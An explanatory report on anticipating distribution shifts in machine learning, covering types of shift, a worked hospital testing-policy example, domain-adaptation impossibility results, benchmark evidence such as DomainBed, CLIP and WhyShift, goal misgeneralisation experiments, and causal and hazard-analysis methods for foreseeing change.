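# Modelling future distribution shifts to make AI systems robust

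## What distribution shift is

A machine-learning system is a computer program that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Its developers usually assume that the new cases will resemble the old ones. Distribution shift occurs when the conditions in which people use the system differ from the conditions that produced its examples. For example, a program that worked well last year can start to make mistakes after a hospital replaces its scanners or an infection spreads through a city. Statisticians, economists and control engineers have all worked on versions of this problem. According to Namkoong's (2025) lecture slides, *Language for Distribution Shifts*, machine-learning researchers studied particular types of shift in the 2000s, and many papers with new algorithms followed in the 2010s.

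Modelling future shifts means predicting, before a system is released, which changes it is likely to encounter, so that its developers can prepare for them. The terms for describing these changes come mostly from elementary probability.

### Distributions, risk and environments

Suppose a program estimates whether a hospital patient has a certain disease. The information it receives about the patient is the input, X, and whether the patient has the disease is the outcome, Y. A distribution is how often each combination of input and outcome occurs in a given setting. If the only input is whether a doctor has ordered a blood test, there are four combinations. In this example, of every 100 patients, 8 are sick and have a test order, 18 are healthy and have one, 2 are sick without one and 72 are healthy without one. Those four shares are the whole distribution. Statisticians write it P(X,Y) and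 call it the joint distribution because it covers inputs and outcomes together. The same idea applies to photographs or paragraphs of text, although nobody could list every combination for them.

To judge the program, a developer picks a loss, which measures how bad a single prediction is (for instance, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one). Risk is the average loss under one distribution. Developers have only a sample of cases, so they calculate the average loss over that sample, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls the empirical risk. With enough examples, the empirical risk comes close to the true risk, but only for the distribution that supplied them, so more data from that distribution does not help with a different one. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) notes that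 even systems with large training sets can fail when the setting changes.

An environment is one setting with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a region or a year. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, label environments with the letter E and define distribution shift as the case where

P(X,Y | E = source) ≠ P(X,Y | E = target).

The source is the environment the training data comes from, and the target is the environment where the system is used. Training lowers the risk in the source but does not control the risk in the target. Butler and colleagues treat the environment only as a label. They write that marking records from before and after the start of COVID-19 as 1 and 2 can help, but that putting probabilities on those labels is not generally useful. A developer who is planning ahead often also wants a shift model, which is an explicit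 statement of which distributions the system may meet in future and, where possible, how likely each one is.

Shift in this sense need not be harmful. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to doctors, defines "dataset shift" more narrowly, as occurring when a system underperforms because its development data do not match the data it receives in use. The wider definition suits planning better, since a developer can first list the possible changes and then find out which of them raise the risk. Some will lower it, for example by making easy cases more common.

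### Types of shift

There are two ways to split a joint distribution into factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The vertical bar means "given". The upper line multiplies how often an input occurs by how often the outcome accompanies that input. The lower line multiplies how often the outcome occurs by how often the input accompanies it. Both lines give the same result, and the standard types of shift are changes in one of these factors.

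Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Statisticians call inputs "covariates". The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do the same with cartoons. The correct label for a drawing of a cat is still "cat", so the relation between picture and label has not changed. The program can still fail because it learned that relation only from photographs, which give it little basis for classifying drawings.

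Conditional shift, or Y|X-shift, is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now goes with a different outcome. For example, Namkoong gives the average rent of a one-bedroom flat as $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. No single prediction is right for both cities, so a program that receives only the number of bedrooms will be badly wrong in one if it was trained in the other. If the developer adds the city to the inputs, this difference becomes a covariate shift, which is a change in how often each city appears. The type of shift therefore depends partly on what the developer chose to record. Namkoong expects conditional shifts wherever the inputs leave out something that matters, which is more often a problem with tabular data than with images.

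Label shift is a change in P(Y), the distribution of the outcome (or "label"), while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, more people have flu in winter, but flu causes the same fever and cough as in summer. *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends describing a shift as label shift when the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms, and as covariate shift when the input causes the outcome.

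These types overlap, because both lines describe the same distribution. Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too. For example, a cough is stronger evidence of flu in January than in July. Label shift is still worth naming separately because it is easier to correct. A developer who knows the new frequencies of the outcomes can work out the rest of the new distribution. Butler and colleagues also describe a converse of label shift, in which P(Y) stays fixed and P(X|Y) changes, as when new imaging equipment produces different pictures of the same illness. They add that in healthcare, several parts of the distribution change together more often than not.

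A real case from the textbook shows that distribution shift can be hard to classify. A startup wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had blood from patients but struggled to get any from healthy men of the same age, so it asked university students to donate instead. A program could then separate the sick from the healthy almost perfectly, using age, hormone levels, diet and other differences unrelated to the disease. The textbook classifies this as extreme covariate shift. That seems incomplete, because if the older men in the data were mostly patients, the data also misrepresented how often older men are sick, which is an error in P(Y|X). Either way, the usual remedy of giving extra weight to training examples that resemble the target population was unlikely to work, because the company had few or no examples of healthy older men.

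Terminology varies. A change in P(Y|X) is called "concept shift" in the textbook and "semantic shift" in the survey by Tamang and colleagues. Label shift is also called "target shift".

### The hospital example

One example, used again in later sections, is small enough to work through by hand. It simplifies one in Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*. Their program classifies disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there is one. They took the idea from earlier work by Subbaswamy and colleagues, whose *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) also examined how well models that diagnose sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) perform when doctors change their test-ordering habits. The version here has only one input, whether a test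 was ordered.

An order for a laboratory test is informative because doctors tend to test the patients they are worried about. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how informative these orders are, using the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of 272 common tests, the presence of an order was significantly associated with the patient's odds of survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests in a further comparison, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival more accurately than the result did.

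Now suppose that 10% of patients have the disease, and that doctors order the test for 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Setting the two forms of the joint distribution equal and dividing by P(X) gives Bayes' rule:

P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y) / P(X)

For a patient with an order, the chance of disease is therefore

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

For a patient without one it is 0.02 / 0.74, or about 2.7%. A program with enough data from this hospital will learn these two numbers.

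Then the hospital adopts a policy of wider testing. Doctors now order the test for 90% of the sick and 60% of the healthy. The disease is exactly as common as before, but the chance of disease given an order becomes

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, test ordered | 80 | 90 |
| Healthy, test ordered | 180 | 540 |
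| Sick, no test | 20 | 10 |
| Healthy, no test | 720 | 360 |
| Chance of disease if a doctor ordered the test | 31% | 14% |
| Chance of disease if not | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The program goes on reporting 31% for every patient with an order, more than twice the true figure. If the hospital uses it to raise an alarm for those patients, false alarms go from 180 to 540 per 1,000 patients. Meanwhile its estimate for untested patients is as good as ever, so anyone who checked only that group would conclude that the program was healthy. (The exact match at 2.7% is a product of these particular numbers. Under both policies a sick patient is a quarter as likely as a healthy one to go without a test. Most real policy changes would move both estimates, though seldom by the same amount.)

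P(Y) has stayed at 10% but P(X|Y) has changed, so this is the same type of shift as the new imaging equipment. In the upper line, the share of patients with an order has risen from 26% to 63%, and what an order indicates about a patient has also changed. This is a conditional shift, so a developer who prepared only for covariate shift would have prepared for the wrong type of shift.

The kind of shift is also hard to recognise from the inputs alone. Suppose the developer learns that 63% of patients now have orders, but does not yet know who turned out to be sick. If this is covariate shift, an order still means a 31% chance of disease, and about 20% of all patients must now be sick. If it is label shift, with doctors testing 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy as before, then 72% of patients must be sick and an order means a 91% chance of disease. If it is the change of policy, an order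 means a 14% chance. All three explanations fit the share of patients with orders, so the developer needs either outcomes or some knowledge of the hospital to choose between them. An epidemic that left 72% of patients sick would be hard to miss, but the covariate-shift explanation is quite believable.

Butler and colleagues open their paper with a fictional case of the same mistake. A sepsis program fails at a second hospital, and investigators reweight the data as if the problem were covariate shift, which barely helps. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the right fix is to calibrate the measurements.

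In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert from the software company Epic Systems because of spurious alarms. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, attribute the alarms to changes in the patient population during the COVID-19 pandemic, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would also be a conditional shift. Their account is plausible, but their letter includes no measurements that would distinguish a changed relationship from a rise in the number of very ill patients.

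### Anticipating, withstanding and adapting

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made distributional shift a named safety problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists it among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They worried most about errors that nobody notices. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones, yet often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. They wanted a system to usually perform well on the new distribution, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

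Developers can respond to shift in three ways, and the hospital example has room for all of them.

The developer can anticipate the shift before release. In the hospital example, the developer would ask whether the testing policy might change, work out that an order could come to mean 14%, and design for that. The developer could leave the order out of the inputs, so that no change in testing policy can affect the program. But the program would then be much less useful, because without the order it can only report 10% for everybody. Thams and colleagues argue that ignoring test-related information can be overly conservative when the change in policy is limited. They prefer to test the program against a bounded set of plausible changes, called a robustness set.

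A program withstands a shift if it keeps performing acceptably even though nobody foresaw the shift. The developer might train it on records from many hospitals, hoping that whatever works in all of them will work in the next one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* reports that this approach helped in speech recognition. Or the program might pass unusual cases to a doctor. Neither measure requires anyone to foresee a specific change, such as a new testing policy.

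The remaining option is to adapt after the shift, by collecting outcomes under the new policy and replacing 31% with 14%. Until that correction is made, patients get the wrong estimate. Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018), call methods that need data from the target setting reactive, and note that developers often don't have data from every possible setting while the system is learning. Butler and colleagues add that retraining takes computing power and time, and that privacy law can prohibit it.

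The same technique can count as anticipating a shift or withstanding one, depending on what the developer knew. Training on data from many hospitals, for example, is anticipation if the developer picked them because their testing policies differ. A shift is anticipated if the developer's shift model includes it, and unanticipated otherwise. From here on, this report focuses on anticipation and how to balance it against withstanding shifts nobody foresaw. Anticipation lets a developer reason about a change before any data from it exist, but someone has to specify the change first. In the hospital example, that would probably have to be someone who knows how doctors there decide to order a test.

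## Whether robustness requires a model of future shifts

Writing a shift model takes time and expert knowledge, and the result may be wrong. A developer could reasonably ask whether to skip it, train on the widest range of data available and hope that this is enough. Computer scientists have proved a version of the claim that every method relies on some assumption about how future conditions will differ from past ones. Whether the developer has to write this assumption down as an explicit shift model is a practical judgement, and there is good evidence against requiring it as a general rule.

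### Two futures with the same training data

Suppose a hospital's laboratory machine prints a one-letter code for each blood sample. In the training data, every patient with code A was sick and every patient with code B was healthy. The hospital then buys a new machine, which prints C for half of the patients and D for the other half. In one possible future, C means sick and D means healthy, and in another the meanings are swapped. The training data are identical in both futures, because they contain only A and B.

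A program can answer in four ways:

| Program's answers | Error if C means sick | Error if D means sick |
|---|---|---|
| C sick, D healthy | 0% | 100% |
| C healthy, D sick | 100% | 0% |
| Both sick | 50% | 50% |
| Both healthy | 50% | 50% |

In every row the two error rates add up to 100%. Neither a better algorithm nor data from a million more patients with codes A and B can change that. Records from the new machine without outcomes don't help either, since they show only that C and D are equally common. The manual for the new machine would resolve the ambiguity, but it is information from outside the data.

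Both futures are also consistent with covariate shift. In both, A still means sick and B still means healthy, and no past patient had a C or a D that could contradict either reading. A developer who assumes covariate shift has therefore assumed something about the future, but not enough to choose an answer.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this kind of example into a general result. Domain adaptation means learning from a source distribution in order to predict in a different target distribution. In their setting, the algorithm receives inputs with outcomes from the source, and inputs without outcomes from the target. They examined three assumptions that researchers often make:

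- Covariate shift: P(Y|X) stays the same.
- Similar inputs: the two distributions of inputs are close. The distance *d* is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs on which two candidate rules disagree.
- A shared rule: at least one of the candidate rules works well in both places. The number λ is the lowest total that any single rule achieves when the developer adds its source error to its target error.

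They proved that covariate shift is not enough to guarantee success when combined with only a shared rule or only similar inputs. In both cases, for any algorithm and any finite number of examples, some way of assigning outcomes satisfies the two assumptions but leaves the algorithm with an error of at least 50%, no better than a coin toss, at least half of the time.

Similar inputs and a shared rule together do suffice, by an earlier result from 2006. For every candidate rule,

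target error ≤ source error + λ + *d*.

If a rule is wrong on 3% of source cases, λ is 0.02 and *d* is 0.04, then the rule is wrong on at most 9% of target cases. A developer can estimate *d* from inputs alone. But λ includes error on target cases, so a developer who has no outcomes from the target has to make an assumption about its size.

The proofs use a subtler version of the two machines. In one proof, the training inputs are points on a line at odd multiples of a tiny step, all with the outcome "healthy", and the future inputs are at the even multiples. The two sets share no points, but they interleave so finely that any cut-off divides both in almost the same proportions. In one future the even points are all healthy, like their neighbours, and in the other they are all sick.

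These results concern the worst case, in which the outcomes happen to be the ones that defeat the chosen algorithm, so they rule out a guarantee but don't predict failure in a typical hospital. They also apply only to algorithms that must give an answer for every input. A program that refers every C and D to a doctor avoids the dilemma but takes up the doctor's time. On the other hand, the algorithms in these theorems have access to inputs from the target, which a developer planning for next year does not.

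Ben-David and colleagues also warn that reweighting, the usual remedy for covariate shift, can increase error. In a version of their example with numbers added, a test gives patients scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the program may only choose a cut-off, below which it reports "sick" and above which it reports "healthy". In the training data, patients are sick up to 0.7, healthy from 0.7 to 0.9, and sick again above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which is wrong for 10% of patients. If all future patients score above 0.9, a developer who reweights will count only the training patients in that range, all of whom were sick, and will move the cut-off to 1. If the future patients are also sick, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to 0%. If the relation has changed and they are healthy, it raises the error from 0% to 100%. The developer sees the same data in both cases,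 so cannot tell from it whether reweighting will help.

More data helps less than one might hope. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about how the source and target distributions are related, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples can be target inputs without outcomes, which are often easy to collect, but they can't be collected until the target distribution exists.

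### Assumptions that nobody writes down

The strong claim does not follow from any of this, because a developer can rely on an assumption without spelling it out. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) do so deliberately in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*. They accept that no method can protect against every possible environment without some restriction on how environments differ, so they assume that past and future environments are drawn from the same distribution, which they never specify. They point out that more detailed assumptions about shifts are often hard to justify and impossible to test.

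Suppose a developer has records from 20 hospitals. For each candidate program, the method calculates the risk in every hospital, fits a smooth curve to the 20 results, and uses the curve to find the level below which the risk should stay in, for example, 90% of hospitals. It then selects the program with the lowest such level. The developer does not have to decide whether the hospitals differ in their scanners, patients or testing policies. Eastwood and colleagues report better results than the leading alternatives on several standard datasets.

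This is a real alternative to an explicit shift model, but it still relies on assumptions about the future. It assumes that the next hospital is drawn from the same pool as the first 20, which would no longer hold if a new national guideline changed testing policy everywhere at once. The smooth curve also extends beyond the worst of the 20 hospitals, and its shape there is a guess about how bad a new hospital could be. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that different ways of smoothing encode different guesses. Because the guess is contained in a technical setting, a reviewer could easily miss it.

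Older and better-known evidence against specialised methods comes from DomainBed, a set of standard tests that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. By then researchers had published dozens of algorithms for generalising to new environments, each with its own assumption about what stays the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of them with ordinary training, which just minimises the empirical risk. They used seven collections of images, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They repeatedly trained networks on all but one environment and tested them on the one left out, training 45,900 networks in total.

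Ordinary training classified 67.0% of the images correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the best specialised method and 65.5% for the worst. The researchers tried three ways of choosing each method's settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of them. With a larger network and careful tuning, ordinary training also beat the best published averages on four standard collections.

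DomainBed is good evidence that an off-the-shelf assumption about what stays the same helps little. It is weaker evidence against shift models, because even ordinary training included assumptions about the future. For most collections, the researchers randomly cropped and flipped the training images, altered their colours and turned some of them grey. Each change reflects a guess that later images may differ in that respect without changing their labels. The researchers also did not use their knowledge of future shifts when they knew exactly what would change. In a collection of rotated handwritten digits, they ruled out rotating the training images because that would use too much prior knowledge. This rule is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it means that the study did not measure how much foresight helps.

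One exception is a collection of coloured digits, in which the environment affects the relation between image and label, so the shift is conditional. A method called invariant risk minimization looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. When the researchers chose settings using data from the hidden environment, the method scored 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training. When they used data from the training environments alone, it scored 51.8%, against 52.0%, so its advantage depended on having some information about the hidden environment.

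Ordinary training can match the specialised methods without being robust. In the same comparison, it correctly classified only 47.2% of photographs of wild animals taken at new locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every method, including ordinary training, depends on an assumption that nobody can test in advance, and that "only time can tell" whether the assumption was a good one.

### Very broad training data

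A more serious challenge to the strong claim came from larger datasets. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) compared CLIP with a conventional network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both classified about 76% of ImageNet's own test photographs correctly. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the conventional network was right 25% of the time and CLIP 60%, although nobody had built a model of the shift to sketches.

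CLIP may handle sketches well because the internet is full of them, so they were hardly a new condition. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation by removing the images most similar to the test images from a large web dataset and retraining CLIP. Its overall performance stayed high, so it had not merely memorised near copies. A year later, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and other colleagues removed whole styles instead, for example by training only on natural photographs. They found that examples in the same style as the test images accounted for a significant part of CLIP's performance. Together, the two experiments suggest that broad training works largely because the data already contain the kinds of conditions the model later meets, even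 if no single example matches closely.

A developer who relies on breadth is therefore assuming that the data already covers future conditions. This is sometimes reasonable. Records from a thousand hospitals probably include some hospitals that test widely, but they would not if every hospital followed the same guideline, however many patients the records covered. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a doctoral thesis on how models learn from broad data, similarly argues that making a model larger gives diminishing returns unless its training signal also improves. It calls good generalisation under distribution shift "extremely hard".

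Training on broad data can also fail when the data include the later condition. In the hospital example, a patient with a test order has a 31% chance of disease under the old policy and a 14% chance under the new one. If a developer pools equal numbers of patients from both policies, 170 of the 890 patients with an order are sick, so the program learns to report 19%, which is wrong under either policy. The extra data would help only if the inputs also showed which policy was in force. Someone would have to think about testing policies to know that such an input is needed.

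Current models have far broader training than CLIP and perform very well on average. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent that performance is, using 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Each group of four questions had an original and three close variants that changed details such as names or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all four tries at each of the four versions.

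Distribution shift explains only part of this result. A model that was right 97% of the time, with random errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time, so some drop was inevitable. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from models answering the identical question correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. Kelly and colleagues had also kept only questions that at least one model had failed in earlier trials, so the scores do not reflect performance in everyday use.

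Some of the errors do look like failures under shift. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Across all 18 models, 78 of 108 attempts at that variant were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 attempts at the other three. In 8% of all wrong answers, the model missed the detail that had changed and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Broad training has made such errors rare, but it gives developers little indication of which small change will cause the next one.

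### Foreseeing which feature will vary

The value of foresight is easiest to measure when researchers control what changes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses CoinRun, a simple video game that a program, or agent, learns by trial and error. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

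Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards, much as both readings of C and D fitted the same hospital records.

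The score alone would not have made the problem obvious. In a later version of the experiment, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59% of levels, because the coin was often in its path. A program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. The game already generated a great variety of levels, but this had not prevented the failure because the coin was always at the right-hand end. The developer had to vary the coin's position, but did not need to predict where coins would appear in future, or how often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

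The 2% figure is not general. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area around one corner where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large. They also knew which feature would change, because they changed it themselves. Another of their experiments shows how hard that can be to guess. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it usually chose the gem. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, which the training did not settle.

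In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the proportion of training levels in which the intended goal and an accidental one required different behaviour. With ordinary training, agents pursued the accidental goal until that proportion reached about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third.

They explain that an agent ignoring the cheese loses reward only in the levels where the cheese is somewhere unusual. If those are 2% of the levels, and the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, ignoring the cheese lowers the average reward by at most 0.02. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average can therefore produce either an agent that seeks the cheese or one that ignores it.

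They then tried a method that searches for the levels with the most regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent earns in a level and the best possible reward there. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the method gives it more of those levels. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of this method worked when only 1% of levels separated the two goals. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero proportion they tried, down to 0.001%, but it relied on knowing the best possible reward exactly. When one version had to estimate that reward in the most complicated game, it did worse than ordinary training.

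This is the best evidence so far that a developer can manage without knowing in advance which feature will matter. But when none of the original levels separated the two goals, the method succeeded only if someone had built it an editor that could change them into levels that did, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

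## Finding out what could change

Someone must identify a possible shift before a developer can prepare for it. The most systematic way to identify shifts is to draw a diagram of how the data are generated and ask who or what could change each part. Evidence from past shifts also helps, because it indicates which kinds of change have reduced accuracy the most.

### Drawing how the data come about

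Suppose a program uses census answers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The developer lists the variables and draws an arrow from each one to whatever it directly affects. In a very simple version, age affects schooling, schooling affects occupation, and schooling and occupation both affect income. This drawing is a causal graph. If the arrows are right, the joint distribution splits into one factor for each variable:

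P(age, schooling, occupation, income) = P(age) P(schooling | age) P(occupation | schooling) P(income | schooling, occupation)

Each factor describes one mechanism, such as how people with a given education end up in particular jobs. If employers stop asking for degrees, P(occupation | schooling) changes and the other three factors stay the same. Researchers call an outside change like this an intervention. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) points out that a program with the right causal model can adapt by updating only the few mechanisms that changed, if shifts work this way.

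The developer can then go through the graph with a fixed set of questions:

| Source of change | Question | Example for the income program |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Who will appear in the data more often, or for the first time? | Young people leave the region to find work |
| Measurement and recording | Who collects each variable, and with what form or instrument? | The census bureau rewords its question about working hours |
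| Policies of people who act on the data | Whose decisions affect the inputs? | Employers stop asking for degrees |
| Meaning of the label | Who defines the outcome, and could the definition change? | Inflation turns $50,000 into a modest income |
| Unrecorded causes | What affects the outcome but is missing from the data? | Local wages differ between regions |
| New tools or uses | What might people add, remove or use differently? | A bank starts using the program to assess loan applicants |

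Recording habits are easy to overlook because they seem unrelated to the outcome. *Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes programs that were supposed to predict COVID-19 risk from scans but had picked up on the fonts hospitals used to label the scans. Hospitals with more serious cases used particular fonts, so the font predicted the risk. If a hospital had changed its labelling software, such a program could have stopped predicting risk correctly.

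One failure can also have several possible sources. Liu, Cui and colleagues report that the developers of the Epic sepsis alert used data from about 400,000 patients in three health systems, collected from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the alert, and a later outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The patients may have differed from those in the original data, or the hospitals may have tested patients or recorded data differently. The label may also have changed, because an international group of doctors redefined sepsis in 2016. The 67% figure does not distinguish between these explanations, but a developer who had gone through the table in 2015 could have asked about each one.

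New tools and uses need separate attention because they can add variables or arrows that were not in the original graph. The program itself can add an arrow if people change their behaviour in response to its predictions. It helps to have people who produce the data, such as nurses or survey staff, check the graph, because they are likely to hear about a new form or machine before the developer does.

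A planner can also use such a list directly. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents shifts as interventions on a causal model, so that a planner can calculate how well a plan would work under each one. If it is unknown which shift has occurred, the planner keeps updating its estimate of how likely each one is, along with its estimate of the current state of the environment.

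### Hazard analysis and expert judgement

Safety engineers have long had methods for anticipating failures. In a hazard and operability study, which comes from the chemical industry, a team takes each part of a plant, writes down what should happen there, and applies a fixed list of guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than". A developer can do the same with the arrows of a causal graph. For the arrow from a doctor's worry to a test order, the developer would use the guide words to consider whether doctors might stop ordering the test, order it for nearly everyone, order it later or switch to a different test.

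In failure mode and effects analysis, the team lists the ways each component of the system could fail and scores each failure by how serious it is, how often it might happen and how hard it would be to notice. The last score is especially useful for conditional shifts, which are hard to notice from the inputs alone.

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking experts for their judgement. Several experts separately write down possible changes, often with a rough probability for each, then compare reasons and revise their answers. They start separately because otherwise the first person to speak tends to set the agenda. The experts should have different jobs, since a laboratory manager and a billing clerk will know about different upcoming changes.

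Nobody seems to have measured how many real distribution shifts any of these methods catch. To find out, teams would have to date their lists, wait, and count how many of the shifts that later occurred were on them. Asking experts what they would have predicted in the past is quicker but less convincing, because they already know what happened. For now, the argument for these methods is that they take little effort and make people consider parts of the process they would otherwise skip, but filling in a worksheet doesn't show that the list is complete.

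### Splitting a loss of accuracy

Once a shift has happened, a developer with outcomes from both settings can estimate how much of the drop in performance came from covariate shift and how much from conditional shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces a method for this. P(Y|X) can only be compared for inputs that occur in both settings, so the method constructs a shared distribution that gives most weight to inputs that are common in both.

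Suppose a program predicts whether people have a job. In the source, 80% of people are young and 20% are old, and in the target the proportions are reversed. The program is wrong about 10% of young people and 20% of old people in the source, but 20% and 30% in the target. If p and q are a group's shares in the source and target, its weight in the shared distribution is proportional to pq/(p + q). Here that gives each group a weight of one half. The error then rises in three steps:

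| Mix of ages | Error rates by age | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 12% |
| Shared | Source | 15% |
| Shared | Target | 25% |
| Target | Target | 28% |

The middle step changes only the relation between input and outcome, so 10 of the 16 points come from conditional shift. The other 6 come from covariate shift.

Namkoong explains in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* that each step suggests a different remedy. If the first step is large, the target has more of the cases that the program already found difficult, and reweighting the training data may help. If the last step is large, the target contains cases that were rare or absent in the source, so the developer should collect and label more of them. If the middle step is large, the developer needs new outcome data or additional inputs. For example, a program trained in West Virginia without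 information about education did worse in Maryland, and the method attributed the drop to conditional shift.

With many inputs, nobody could draw up such a table by hand. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky instead train a second program to predict whether each record came from the source or the target. They give the most weight to the records it cannot confidently assign to either.

The method splits a loss between parts of the distribution, not between causes. In the hospital example, the new testing policy raises the share of patients with a false alarm or a missed diagnosis from 20% to 55%. The method would attribute 7 of those 35 points to conditional shift, although a single decision about testing caused the whole increase. A developer can use the method to find a possible remedy, but still needs the causal graph to work out what happened and whether it could happen again.

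### The tabular testbed

The largest application of this method is WhyShift, a testbed that uses tabular data (records arranged in rows and columns). *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 5 datasets and 22 methods. The August 2025 version covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs of source and target distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 combinations of a method and its settings. In both versions, conditional shifts were the most common kind.

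The 2023 results include seven settings chosen to show a range of shifts. The datasets come from the US census and traffic records. R² measures how well a program's accuracy in the source predicts its accuracy in the target, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Prediction | Source and target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
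| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

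Liu, Wang and colleagues created the last shift artificially, by changing the proportions of younger and older people, because they found few natural examples of strong covariate shift.

Across the wider set, they report that conditional shift caused over half of the loss in 87.2% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. This figure is inexact, because elsewhere they put the share of pairs with mainly conditional shift at 80%, and the conference version gives 169 as the number of all pairs in the seven settings, including at least one that lost only 6.4 points. Both figures still show that conditional shift is clearly dominant.

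Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that the reason is missing inputs, as with the rents in Manhattan and Pittsburgh. The census form does not record the local economic and political conditions that affect income. They expect this to happen less often in vision and language, where the pixels or words usually contain most of the information needed for the right answer. This seems right for labels that people can read off the input, but many questions put to language models omit information needed to answer them. For example, the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" depends on the date and the country.

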